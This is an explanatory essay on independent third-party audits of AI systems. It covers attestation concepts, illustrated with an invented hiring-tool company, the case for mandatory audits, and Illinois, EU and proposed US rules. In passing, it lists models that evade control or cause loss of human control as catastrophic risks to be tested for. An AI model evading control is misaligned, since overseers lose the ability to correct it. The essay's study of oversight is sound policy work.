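# Independent third-party audits of AI: when to require them and who should be allowed to carry them out

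## What is a third-party attestation of an AI system?

A third-party attestation is a signed conclusion, by someone independent of the party being examined, about whether a stated claim is true or the party meets a stated requirement. The conclusion is based on an audit, which is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria. Accountants have long done this for company accounts, and certifiers for electrical goods and children's toys. The practice is newer for AI. New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring software, and American states passed laws on outside AI assessors in 2026.

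People use the terms for assessing AI systems loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) observes that "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" often serve as synonyms, and EY's *AI assessments* notes that some people call even investigative journalism an audit.

Larch, an invented company, sells a program that scores job applications. Each employer sets a cut-off, and applicants who score above it go forward to interview. Larch claims that its tool meets a stated fairness requirement. When applicants are compared by sex or by ethnicity, the proportion of each group that goes forward must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's proportion. By Larch's figures, 30 of every 100 men and 26 of every 100 women went forward in the first half of 2026. The women's rate is 87% of the men's, so the tool meets the requirement for sex if the figures are right.

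### Who checks, and for whom

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, distinguishes first-party, second-party and third-party checks. A first-party check comes from whoever provides the thing being checked, as when Larch's own engineers check the figures. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a bank that is thinking of buying the tool. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest, such as an accounting firm that has no use for the tool.

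Under these definitions, a consultant who works for Larch and under its control carries out a first-party check, even if the report is on the consultant's own letterhead. The definitions list a regulator acting for consumers as an example of a second party, because it represents users. They define independence as freedom from another's control or authority and don't mention money, so a firm that Larch chooses and pays can still count as a third party. Bogen instead treats independence as a matter of degree, and asks who decides which systems the checker sees, which questions she may ask and whether her findings are made public.

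An attestation involves three roles, which ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. Larch is the responsible party (and, in an audit, the auditee) because it built the tool and makes the claim. The practitioner examines the claim and signs the report. The users, here employers, job applicants and perhaps a regulator, rely on the report. Either Larch or the users may hire the practitioner. Under *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard of the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, Larch must take responsibility for its claim and may not rest it solely on the practitioner's work.

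XRB (2014), the New Zealand standard-setter, calls an engagement an "attestation engagement" when someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter against the criteria, and a "direct engagement" when the practitioner does. Larch might compute the selection ratios and have an auditor check them, or hand over the records and let the auditor compute them. Either kind of engagement can end in a signed third-party conclusion.

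If Larch publishes the report on its website, nobody knows in advance who the users will be. ICAEW advises practitioners to accept such work only if they can picture a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria suit the purpose. This is difficult for a hiring tool because users may need different information. An employer worried about a discrimination suit may want exactly the ratio Larch offers, but a blind applicant whose screen reader garbles the application form learns nothing from it.

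The users need the practitioner's signature because they cannot see the evidence themselves. Larch cannot publish the application records because they are confidential. If it could, anyone could do the division. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this arrangement "evidence-laundering", but does not mean it as an insult. The practitioner reads private evidence and reports a conclusion that depends on facts left out of the report, so the reader has to rely on the practitioner's competence and honesty for that step.

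### Criteria, evidence and conclusion

Criteria are the written requirements against which the auditor judges the auditee. The PCAOB standard requires them to be free from bias, permit reasonably consistent measurement, include everything that would alter the conclusion, and be relevant to the subject. "Our tool is fair" fails the measurement test because two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree. The four-fifths requirement can be measured much more consistently, but it falls short on completeness because it omits age and disability and considers sex and ethnicity separately. The tool could therefore pass on both and still treat black women badly.

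The company, or whoever hires the auditor, normally chooses the criteria, and a careful audit can't make up for poorly chosen ones. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the American standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord, even a perfect examination of the cord leaves the heating element unchecked.

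The PCAOB presumes that evidence from independent sources outside the company is stronger than evidence from within it, and that what the practitioner observes or computes herself is stronger than what others tell her. For Larch, the weakest evidence would be a conversation with the head of data science. Recomputing the ratios from the raw logs would be better, and matching those logs against the employers' own lists of who came to interview would be better still. The practitioner is trying to limit what accountants call attestation risk, the chance that she unknowingly fails to modify her report on a claim that is materially wrong. If this happens and her conclusion is favourable, the result is a false pass.

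The conclusion need not be a plain yes. If the ratios hold for every group but one, she can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the claim "except for" that group. If the departure is grave enough, the opinion is adverse. If Larch refuses to hand over the logs, she should generally disclaim an opinion, which means stating that she has none, or withdraw. A disclaimer is no kind of pass, although a company may be glad if readers take it for one. (ISO and IEC use "attestation" more narrowly, for a statement that the object does meet the requirements, and add that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.)

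### Three kinds of engagement

American accountants offer three kinds of attestation engagement. They differ in assurance, the degree of confidence that the conclusion should give its readers.

In an examination, the practitioner may use any available procedure and gathers enough evidence to reduce attestation risk to a low level. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) uses the current term for the result, "reasonable assurance", while the older PCAOB text uses "high" assurance. At Larch, she would recompute the ratios, confirm a sample of outcomes with employers and test whether anyone could have edited the logs. Her report might end, "In our opinion, the tool's selection ratios for January to June 2026 met the four-fifths requirement in all material respects." A reader can infer that a competent outsider looked for a failure big enough to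 matter and is fairly sure there was none.

A review gives limited assurance. The practitioner mostly asks questions and compares figures to check whether March's ratio is consistent with February's and whether the staff's account of their method makes sense. She ordinarily does not go through the records. She words her conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing came to our attention that caused us to believe" the ratios fell short. The reader can infer little more than that Larch's figures looked consistent to an informed outsider. If Larch's engineers had quietly dropped from the count every applicant who withdrew after a long wait, a review would probably miss it, though an examination would have a fair chance of catching it.

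In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specific steps settled beforehand and reports what she found, without drawing a conclusion. PCAOB's *AT Section 201* allows her to report that no date in a sample of shipping documents fell after 31 December, but not that nothing came to her attention. Her report on Larch might read: "We recomputed the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 500 application records for March 2026. The result was 0.87, the same as in Larch's schedule." A reader can infer that the arithmetic is right for those 500 records. The people who agreed on the steps are responsible for judging whether 500 records were enough, whether March was typical and whether someone should have looked at ethnicity. Under the PCAOB standard, they bear the risk that the steps were insufficient.

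Such a report is useful to readers who agreed to the steps, and the PCAOB standard restricts it to them. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since relaxed its own rules. Its standard for reports dated from 15 July 2021 permits general use and no longer requires the company to make a formal assertion, Thomson Reuters reported. Larch could therefore put such a report on its website, under an audit firm's name, for applicants who had no part in choosing the steps.

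The Journal of Accountancy's article uses an invented case to show how a company ends up with agreed-upon procedures, the engagement that gives the least assurance. A day-care centre advertises that its staffing exceeds the legal minimum, and parents and regulators ask for a report on whether the advertising is accurate. Nobody acts improperly, but the managers do not yet have a reasonable basis for a formal assertion, so their accountant cannot give them an assertion-based examination or a review. They settle for agreed-upon procedures and a general-use report.

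Even when a contract contains an "audit provision", the parties may agree that agreed-upon procedures will do, as the American Center for Audit Quality pointed out (CAQ, 2022). A legislature could have the same problem if it writes "audit" into a statute without defining it. It might then gain little from the requirement, even if it chose an excellent trigger (the condition that makes an audit compulsory).

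### What an audit is not

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. A laboratory might send Larch's tool 10,000 pairs of made-up applications, each pair identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and report the average gap in scores. An auditor can use that number as evidence, but it is not yet a judgement on Larch's claim. Carnahan and Phelps make the same distinction for ordinary products, where testing and inspection produce information and attestation is a separate step.

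Specialists disagree about whether the same people should both generate facts and analyse evidence. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, since the skills seem so different. He counts the tests of dangerous capabilities by METR, an evaluation group, and the UK AI Security Institute as generating facts, and METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic as analysing evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in its audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These audits would both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. The dispute seems to be about how to staff the work, since both sides can accept that a test score is different from a verdict on a claim.

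Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Bogen points out that it can serve different aims, such as discovering unforeseen harms or testing whether a known safeguard holds. Red-teamers at Larch might find that the tool marks down any application with a two-year gap, which a selection ratio might never reveal. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the tool meets the four-fifths requirement, because it did not measure that.

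Certification overlaps with auditing. A certifier attests, as a third party, that a product, system or person meets a standard, often using evidence from an audit. The certifier may then repeat some of the checks to keep the certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw it. A government inspector, by contrast, gets her authority from a statute. She needs no contract with a company such as Larch to inspect it, and her visit can lead to an order or a fine.

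Other terms describe the status of the checkers themselves. Registration is entry on an official public list after filing information, without a test of competence. Certification is confirmation by a public or private body that a person, organisation or system meets a standard. Accreditation is formal confirmation by a recognised authority that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. Licensing is the state's permission to practise, which is mandatory and given only after a check of competence.

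So if Larch's auditor is only registered, applicants know only that she filled in a form. They would learn more from accreditation, but not every checker can be checked by someone else. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, which is a first-party attestation.

### The object of the audit

EY, which sells AI assessments, sorts them by whether they examine governance, conformity with rules or performance. A slightly finer division helps in Larch's case, because "the tool" can mean either the model that produces the scores or the whole arrangement in which an employer uses them.

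The same model can meet the four-fifths requirement at one cut-off score and fail it at another. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the scores of both follow bell curves of the same width, with the men's average slightly higher. At a cut-off that 28% of applicants clear, that gap gives Larch's figures of 30 in every 100 men and 26 in every 100 women going forward. If a popular employer raises the cut-off until only 5% of the same applicants clear it, about 56 in every 1,000 men and 44 in every 1,000 women go forward. Because 44 is less than four-fifths of 56, the requirement is no longer met. An auditor who tested the model at the usual cut-off would have truthfully attested that it met the requirement, but that would not have helped the women who applied to this employer.

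Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes of this kind, in which someone examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. Their remedy for frontier developers is to audit the organisation, including its security and decision-making, and to state one of four levels of assurance. But an audit of the organisation alone could miss problems with the tool. Larch might have excellent procedures for monitoring fairness that accurately show, every month, that the tool falls short.

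The conclusions below could each follow an examination of Larch, all with the same reasonable assurance.

| Object | What the auditor signs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | On a fixed set of 20,000 past applications, at the standard cut-off, the model's scores met the four-fifths requirement. | Employers use other cut-offs and attract other applicants. |
| The system in use | At the employers in the sample, selection ratios from January to June 2026 met the requirement. | Employers outside the sample may differ, and so may later months. |
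| Management and controls | Larch's controls for detecting and correcting unequal selection rates operated effectively from January to June 2026. | The tool may have failed the requirement while Larch was working on a correction. |
| Compliance with a law | Larch met its statutory duties to notify applicants and publish its selection ratios. | The law may set no minimum ratio, so a poor one can be fully compliant. |

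Three kinds of engagement and four objects make twelve possible reports, and Larch could advertise any of them as an independent audit of its AI. A report can also go out of date. Under the PCAOB standard, the practitioner has no duty to keep track of events after signing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If Larch retrains its model on 1 July, the opinion on January to June remains true, but job applications made in August go through a model that no auditor has examined.

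## Why require an outside audit at all?

Larch's job applicants need an auditor because they cannot see the records behind the company's claim. The case for requiring audits by law starts from the same problem and covers any developer whose systems can harm people who know little about them. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest statement of this case for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Several members of the group work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, such as METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a stake in whether audits are required.

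### From private knowledge to a public duty

A developer knows far more about its system than anyone who relies on it. It has the training records, the results of its own tests and its unreleased models. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. An evaluator with that access can send questions to a model and read the replies, but can't tell under what conditions the company ran the tests it reports, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

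Favourable safety claims also help the developer win customers and investors, and managers with a launch date have a reason to ask the safety team for a narrower test or an early sign-off. These pressures can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies. In *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI auditing standards, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s, which listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. After an audit exposed this, the company's president told Congress that the preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" for building the system.

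Some of the evidence for developers' claims ought to stay secret. A detailed account of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon would help a person trying to do it, and a full description of a safeguard makes the safeguard easier to break. Much of the remaining evidence would mean little to a reader without specialist training. Requiring developers to publish their evidence would therefore not be enough to settle whether their claims are true. Like Larch's applicants, the public needs a competent outsider to read the private evidence.

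These arguments predate 2026. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, collected public comments for its 2024 report on AI accountability, and one commenter called self-certification by developers "a clear conflict of interest". Commenters disagreed about the remedy. NTIA recorded that the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, wanted mandatory audits, while the accounting firm PwC proposed a milder rule requiring companies either to disclose their outside assurance or to say that they had none.

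The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by leading developers, says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their own systems so well. That is probably right about finding faults. But an audit also has to give outsiders a reason to believe the result, and a developer's own employees cannot do that, however well they know the system.

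The argument so far shows that outside audits are useful, but not that the law should require them. If customers value a clean audit, good developers will buy one voluntarily, and customers will be wary of developers without one. Brundage and colleagues point out that manufacturers already pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products because people avoid uncertified goods.

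That mechanism depends on the buyer being the person at risk. Someone who buys a faulty toaster may burn her own kitchen down, so she looks for the mark. Larch's buyers are employers, but the people it may wrongly reject are applicants, who have no say in the choice of tool. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model may not be its customers either. Voluntary auditing also puts the cost on the developers who volunteer, while a careless rival can make the same safety claims for less. The largest AI companies have said they would welcome independent monitors, but Senator Adam Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can make them a requirement for all companies.

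Brundage and colleagues recommend eight steps, including making audits a condition of government contracts, but they do not recommend a general legal duty to be audited. One can accept their whole diagnosis and still prefer incentives to compulsion, especially since audits meant to give more confidence cost more.

### What a pass is worth

An audit can lead readers to trust a developer more without making the developer any more deserving of that trust.

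A rise in public trust is poor evidence that an audit regime works. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk, Kühne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were higher. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. But the participants were responding to the label, which looks the same whether the audit was careful or careless.

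A better test is how often the developers that pass actually meet the criteria. Suppose 800 of 1,000 developers comply, and auditors pass 95% of them, or 760. If the auditors also pass 40% of the 200 that don't comply, they give 80 false passes, and about 90% of the 840 certificates are deserved. If they pass only 5% of the non-compliant developers, they give 10 false passes, and about 99% of the certificates are deserved.

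In general, if *c* is the share of developers that comply, *s* the share of compliant developers that pass and *f* the share of non-compliant ones that pass, then:

probability that a developer with a pass complies = *cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

Before an audit, a reader who knows only that 80% of developers comply would be 80% confident that any one of them does. A certificate from the weaker audit raises her confidence by ten points, and one from the stricter audit raises it by nearly twenty. If non-compliant developers passed as often as compliant ones, a certificate would leave her confidence at 80%.

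The result also depends on how common compliance is to begin with. The table keeps the 95% pass rate for compliant developers.

| Share of developers that comply | Confidence after a pass, if 40% of non-compliant developers pass | Confidence after a pass, if 5% of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 20% | 37% | 83% |

How much confidence a pass justifies depends almost entirely on how often auditors pass noncompliant developers. This matters most when compliance is rare, as it may well be in the first years of a new law. How often auditors fail compliant developers matters little. If they passed every compliant developer in the first example, instead of 95%, confidence after a pass in the weaker audit would rise by less than half a percentage point.

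An audit can also change how developers behave before the auditor arrives. A developer with a 40% chance of passing anyway has less reason to spend money fixing its faults than one with a 5% chance. If the stricter audit led half of the 200 non-compliant developers to fix their faults in advance, only 100 would remain non-compliant. That reduction should matter more to the public than the accuracy of the certificates.

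All these rates are invented. A real reader would not know the rate of false passes, the one she most needs, because a false pass looks the same as a deserved one until somebody repeats the work or something goes wrong.

### Disclosure, lawsuits and insurance

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made them hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed the framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By July 2026, several other California bills had lost their audit clauses or were still pending, while business groups objected that AI auditors lacked professional standards. Californians can therefore read what a developer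 promises to do, but they have no independent confirmation that the developer does it.

Even without a formal audit, outsiders can find many problems if they can see a system's outputs. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a program for predicting which offenders would reoffend, rated black people as riskier than white people even after the reporters controlled for criminal records. In 2020 Twitter's users noticed that its tool for cropping photographs favoured white faces, and the company later confirmed it. But outsiders cannot tell from outputs whether a company skipped a safety test, and they cannot examine a dangerous model that it uses only in-house.

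Liability has one advantage over disclosure and audits in that it puts the cost of harm on the party that knows most about the risk. No outsider has to understand the system until somebody sues. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a developer cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Some victims will never sue, since a rejected applicant seldom learns what score she got, let alone why. Brundage and colleagues add that courts have no settled standard of care for frontier AI, and expect audits to help supply one by documenting what a careful company did before anything went wrong.

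If so, audits would make liability work better, but they could also weaken it. In *What Should Be Done*, a mid-2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, former White House staffer Dean Ball suggests that a certified developer might get a safe harbour, meaning legal protection against some claims. In the example above, the weaker audit would give that protection to 80 developers that had not earned it, leaving the people they went on to harm with less legal recourse.

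Insurers have good reason to examine the companies they cover closely, because their own money is at stake. But some exclude harms from AI altogether because they cannot estimate the risk. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers the data they need to set a price. Insurers are therefore more a customer for audits than a substitute for them. Relying on insurers would also direct attention to the losses they expect to pay for, rather than to harms for which nobody files a claim.

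### Government examiners

A government could instead send its own examiners, who take no fee from the company and may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no private firm does. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test models before release and have found safety problems that the developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues report. This is some of the better evidence that outside scrutiny of any kind improves frontier models. But those developers cooperated voluntarily, so we can infer little from it about a developer that would rather not cooperate.

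Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can recruit and retain enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want power over AI concentrated in a single institution. Ball agrees, and adds that government pay scales and purchasing rules would be obstacles. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he cites CAISI itself as evidence. Officials fired its new head within days of hiring him, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the alarm that followed Anthropic's Mythos model. In the same period, by Ball's account, the administration withdrew public access to another Anthropic model, Fable, although nobody could say what standard a company had to meet to get a release approved.

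Ball was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification bodies, so he is not a neutral source. The evidence also concerns one agency under one administration, and better funding or firmer legal protection might fix much of what went wrong. But the lack of a published standard would hamper a private auditor just as much.

Two bills before Congress would assign the testing of AI models to different bodies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026, when neither was law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a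 release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so its sponsors evidently see government testing and lawsuits as compatible. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer could release an advanced model, but would leave the testing to independent verification organizations, or IVOs (outside bodies officially designated or licensed to assess AI). A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also leave testing to IVOs.

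Under both SAFE and MONITOR, the government decides whether a model can be released, but they differ on who gathers the evidence. Most of SAFE's provisions would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The executive branch has moved sooner and taken the opposite approach, with a White House body called the SI Force giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

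An understaffed government agency could let through 40% of bad developers as easily as a compliant private firm could, and a government that is eager to use a model itself may not be the most sceptical judge of it. Requiring approval before release also makes each week of waiting expensive because, as Ball notes, developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market. That is more a reason to have quick and competent examiners, whether public or private, than a reason to have none.

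### Anthropic's case for compulsion

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one of the most prominent advocates of mandatory outside testing. In a March 2024 post, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, the company said it expected some form of third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement for deploying AI models widely. But it thought the details should come from several years of trial and error, because it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today".

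By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer wanted to wait. In an essay that month he proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. The authorities would block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. Anthropic published a framework alongside the essay under which the outside evaluator would review the developer's own risk report and be largely free to publish criticisms of it.

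The committee rightly describes this as a shift towards binding rules, but the shift is smaller than it may look. In its comment to NTIA, Anthropic had already recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The main changes by 2026 were in the urgency and the penalty.

The company has a commercial interest in such a rule. It had already let METR review one of its risk reports, so a general duty would place on its rivals a burden it already partly bears. Passing a credible audit would also help it sell to governments and regulated industries. This interest does not show that the proposal is wrong. As Brundage and colleagues recount, aviation industry leaders championed the 1926 American law that introduced federal certification because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without the law.

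The details of Anthropic's proposals are worth reading closely, especially where the company's interests and the public's may differ. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Amodei models his own proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, but Brundage and colleagues use the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to illustrate what can happen when manufacturers certify too much of their own work.

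### False respectability

Some critics think a weak audit can be worse than none. Customers have reason to be wary of an unaudited system and may run their own tests, but they may stop once it has been audited. Legislators may consider the matter closed, and the developer can show the certificate to anyone who complains. In the worst case in the table above, where 20% of developers comply and 40% of the others pass, almost two passes in three are false, so a reader who takes a certificate at face value is worse informed than one who never saw it.

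Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this charge against the rules that evaluators have written for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity, and then evaluates the company, in which their father has invested. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he decides on a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment overlooks recent jobs and pending offers, and that no such rule can remove an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. If that reading is right, the standard does too little good and also does harm, because readers who hear that an evaluator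 met it are likely to stop asking about the evaluator's connections.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has over 100 signatories and calls on all frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods and the access they had. These conditions would rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest but would do less about personal ones, such as an evaluator having a sister who could offer them a job.

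Defenders of audits can also reply that the alternative to a weak audit is the safety advertising developers already do, not healthy public suspicion. Developers' claims still rest entirely on evaluations they produced themselves or on vendors they selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). Even a mediocre audit with published criteria would give critics more to examine. This reply is only partly convincing, because most people know to discount a company's praise of itself but may not think to discount an independent auditor's approval.

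The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, accepts the objection but still supports audits. Its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The paper sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, and any such conditions have to prevent those three failures. Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, argued in 2025 that assessors need to be free to choose what they investigate and how they describe what they find. A developer that controls either can get a favourable report even from an honest assessor.

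Measurement is hard even for an assessor free of such control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. Until auditors can do this better, nobody will know whether audits pass closer to 5% or 40% of bad developers. A legislature can still require audits because they uncover faults and prompt repairs, but it has much less reason to shield a developer from lawsuits or further inspection for passing one.

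## Should the duty depend on the power of the model and the size of its developer?

A legislature that wants compulsory audits has to decide which developers need them. Auditing every program that uses machine learning would overwhelm the few people able to do the work, and they would spend much of their time on low-risk programs such as spam filters. For general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train the model and the developer's yearly revenue as proxies for danger. A measure of what the model can do would be closer to what they care about but harder to write into a statute.

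### Counting operations

Training runs text through a model in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations:

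training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but only about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

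Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only those. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would be 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The formula also covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A law therefore has to state which stages count.

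Even so, two competent engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, and a developer can work it out before training starts. Brundage and colleagues say proxies like this are common in regulation because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. However, outsiders can seldom calculate the answer themselves, because developers usually keep the inputs secret.

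### The Illinois duty

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American state law to make frontier developers hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The audit duty applies only to developers that meet two conditions. First, the developer must have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total, so the model in the example would become a frontier model if its developer spent another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on later training. Second, the developer and its affiliates must together have had more than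 $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain that trained such a model would qualify. California and New York use the same two figures, as Levi and colleagues note, but neither state requires an audit. New York also sets a third condition, that the computing must have cost more than $100 million.

The developer must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert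 help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

In the framework, the developer has to explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, protects the model from theft and handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The same Section requires the developer to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. It also forbids materially misleading statements about any of this.

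The audit covers only some of the Act's obligations, though Levi and colleagues describe it as covering them in general. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reports safety incidents within 72 hours or protects whistleblowers, because those duties are in other Sections. Oddly, the Act is stricter about substitutes, since a developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one only if the federal law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

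The more serious limit is that the developer writes most of the criteria. The Act lists subjects for the framework to cover but does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A developer could choose lax thresholds, follow them exactly and receive a favourable report, even though the auditor had not established that the thresholds were adequate.

The Act sets conditions for the auditor's competence, independence and access, and also prescribes what the report must contain. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where they apply. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people with real authority to carry out the requirements. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest,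 and explain the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each cut as far as those concerns permit. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. The developer must keep the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

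A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue, so having to publish a bad report probably matters more than the fine. An unfavourable conclusion is not itself a violation, although it could give the attorney general good evidence of one.

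### Outside evaluators in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of such models have extra duties, and can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Brundage and colleagues note that the commitment also covers monitoring after the model is on the market. A developer doesn't need the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

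Both exceptions are reasonable, but either could remove much of the rule's effect. The first spares developers a new round of tests for every minor update, but the developer makes the comparison, at least initially, and has an interest in finding that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The second could apply often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier models in specialised non-profits and government institutes. A company can also avoid the commitment by not signing, though it must then satisfy the AI Act in some other way. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

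The Code requires evaluations of models, while Illinois requires an audit of the company. A signatory with ample revenue that built the 3.6 × 10^25 model and nothing larger would need outside tests in Europe, unless an exception applied, but no audit in Illinois. A European evaluator might discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen. An Illinois auditor need not look for that, but might discover that a company's managers had ignored such a result, which the evaluator would have no reason to ask about.

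### What falling costs do to a fixed line

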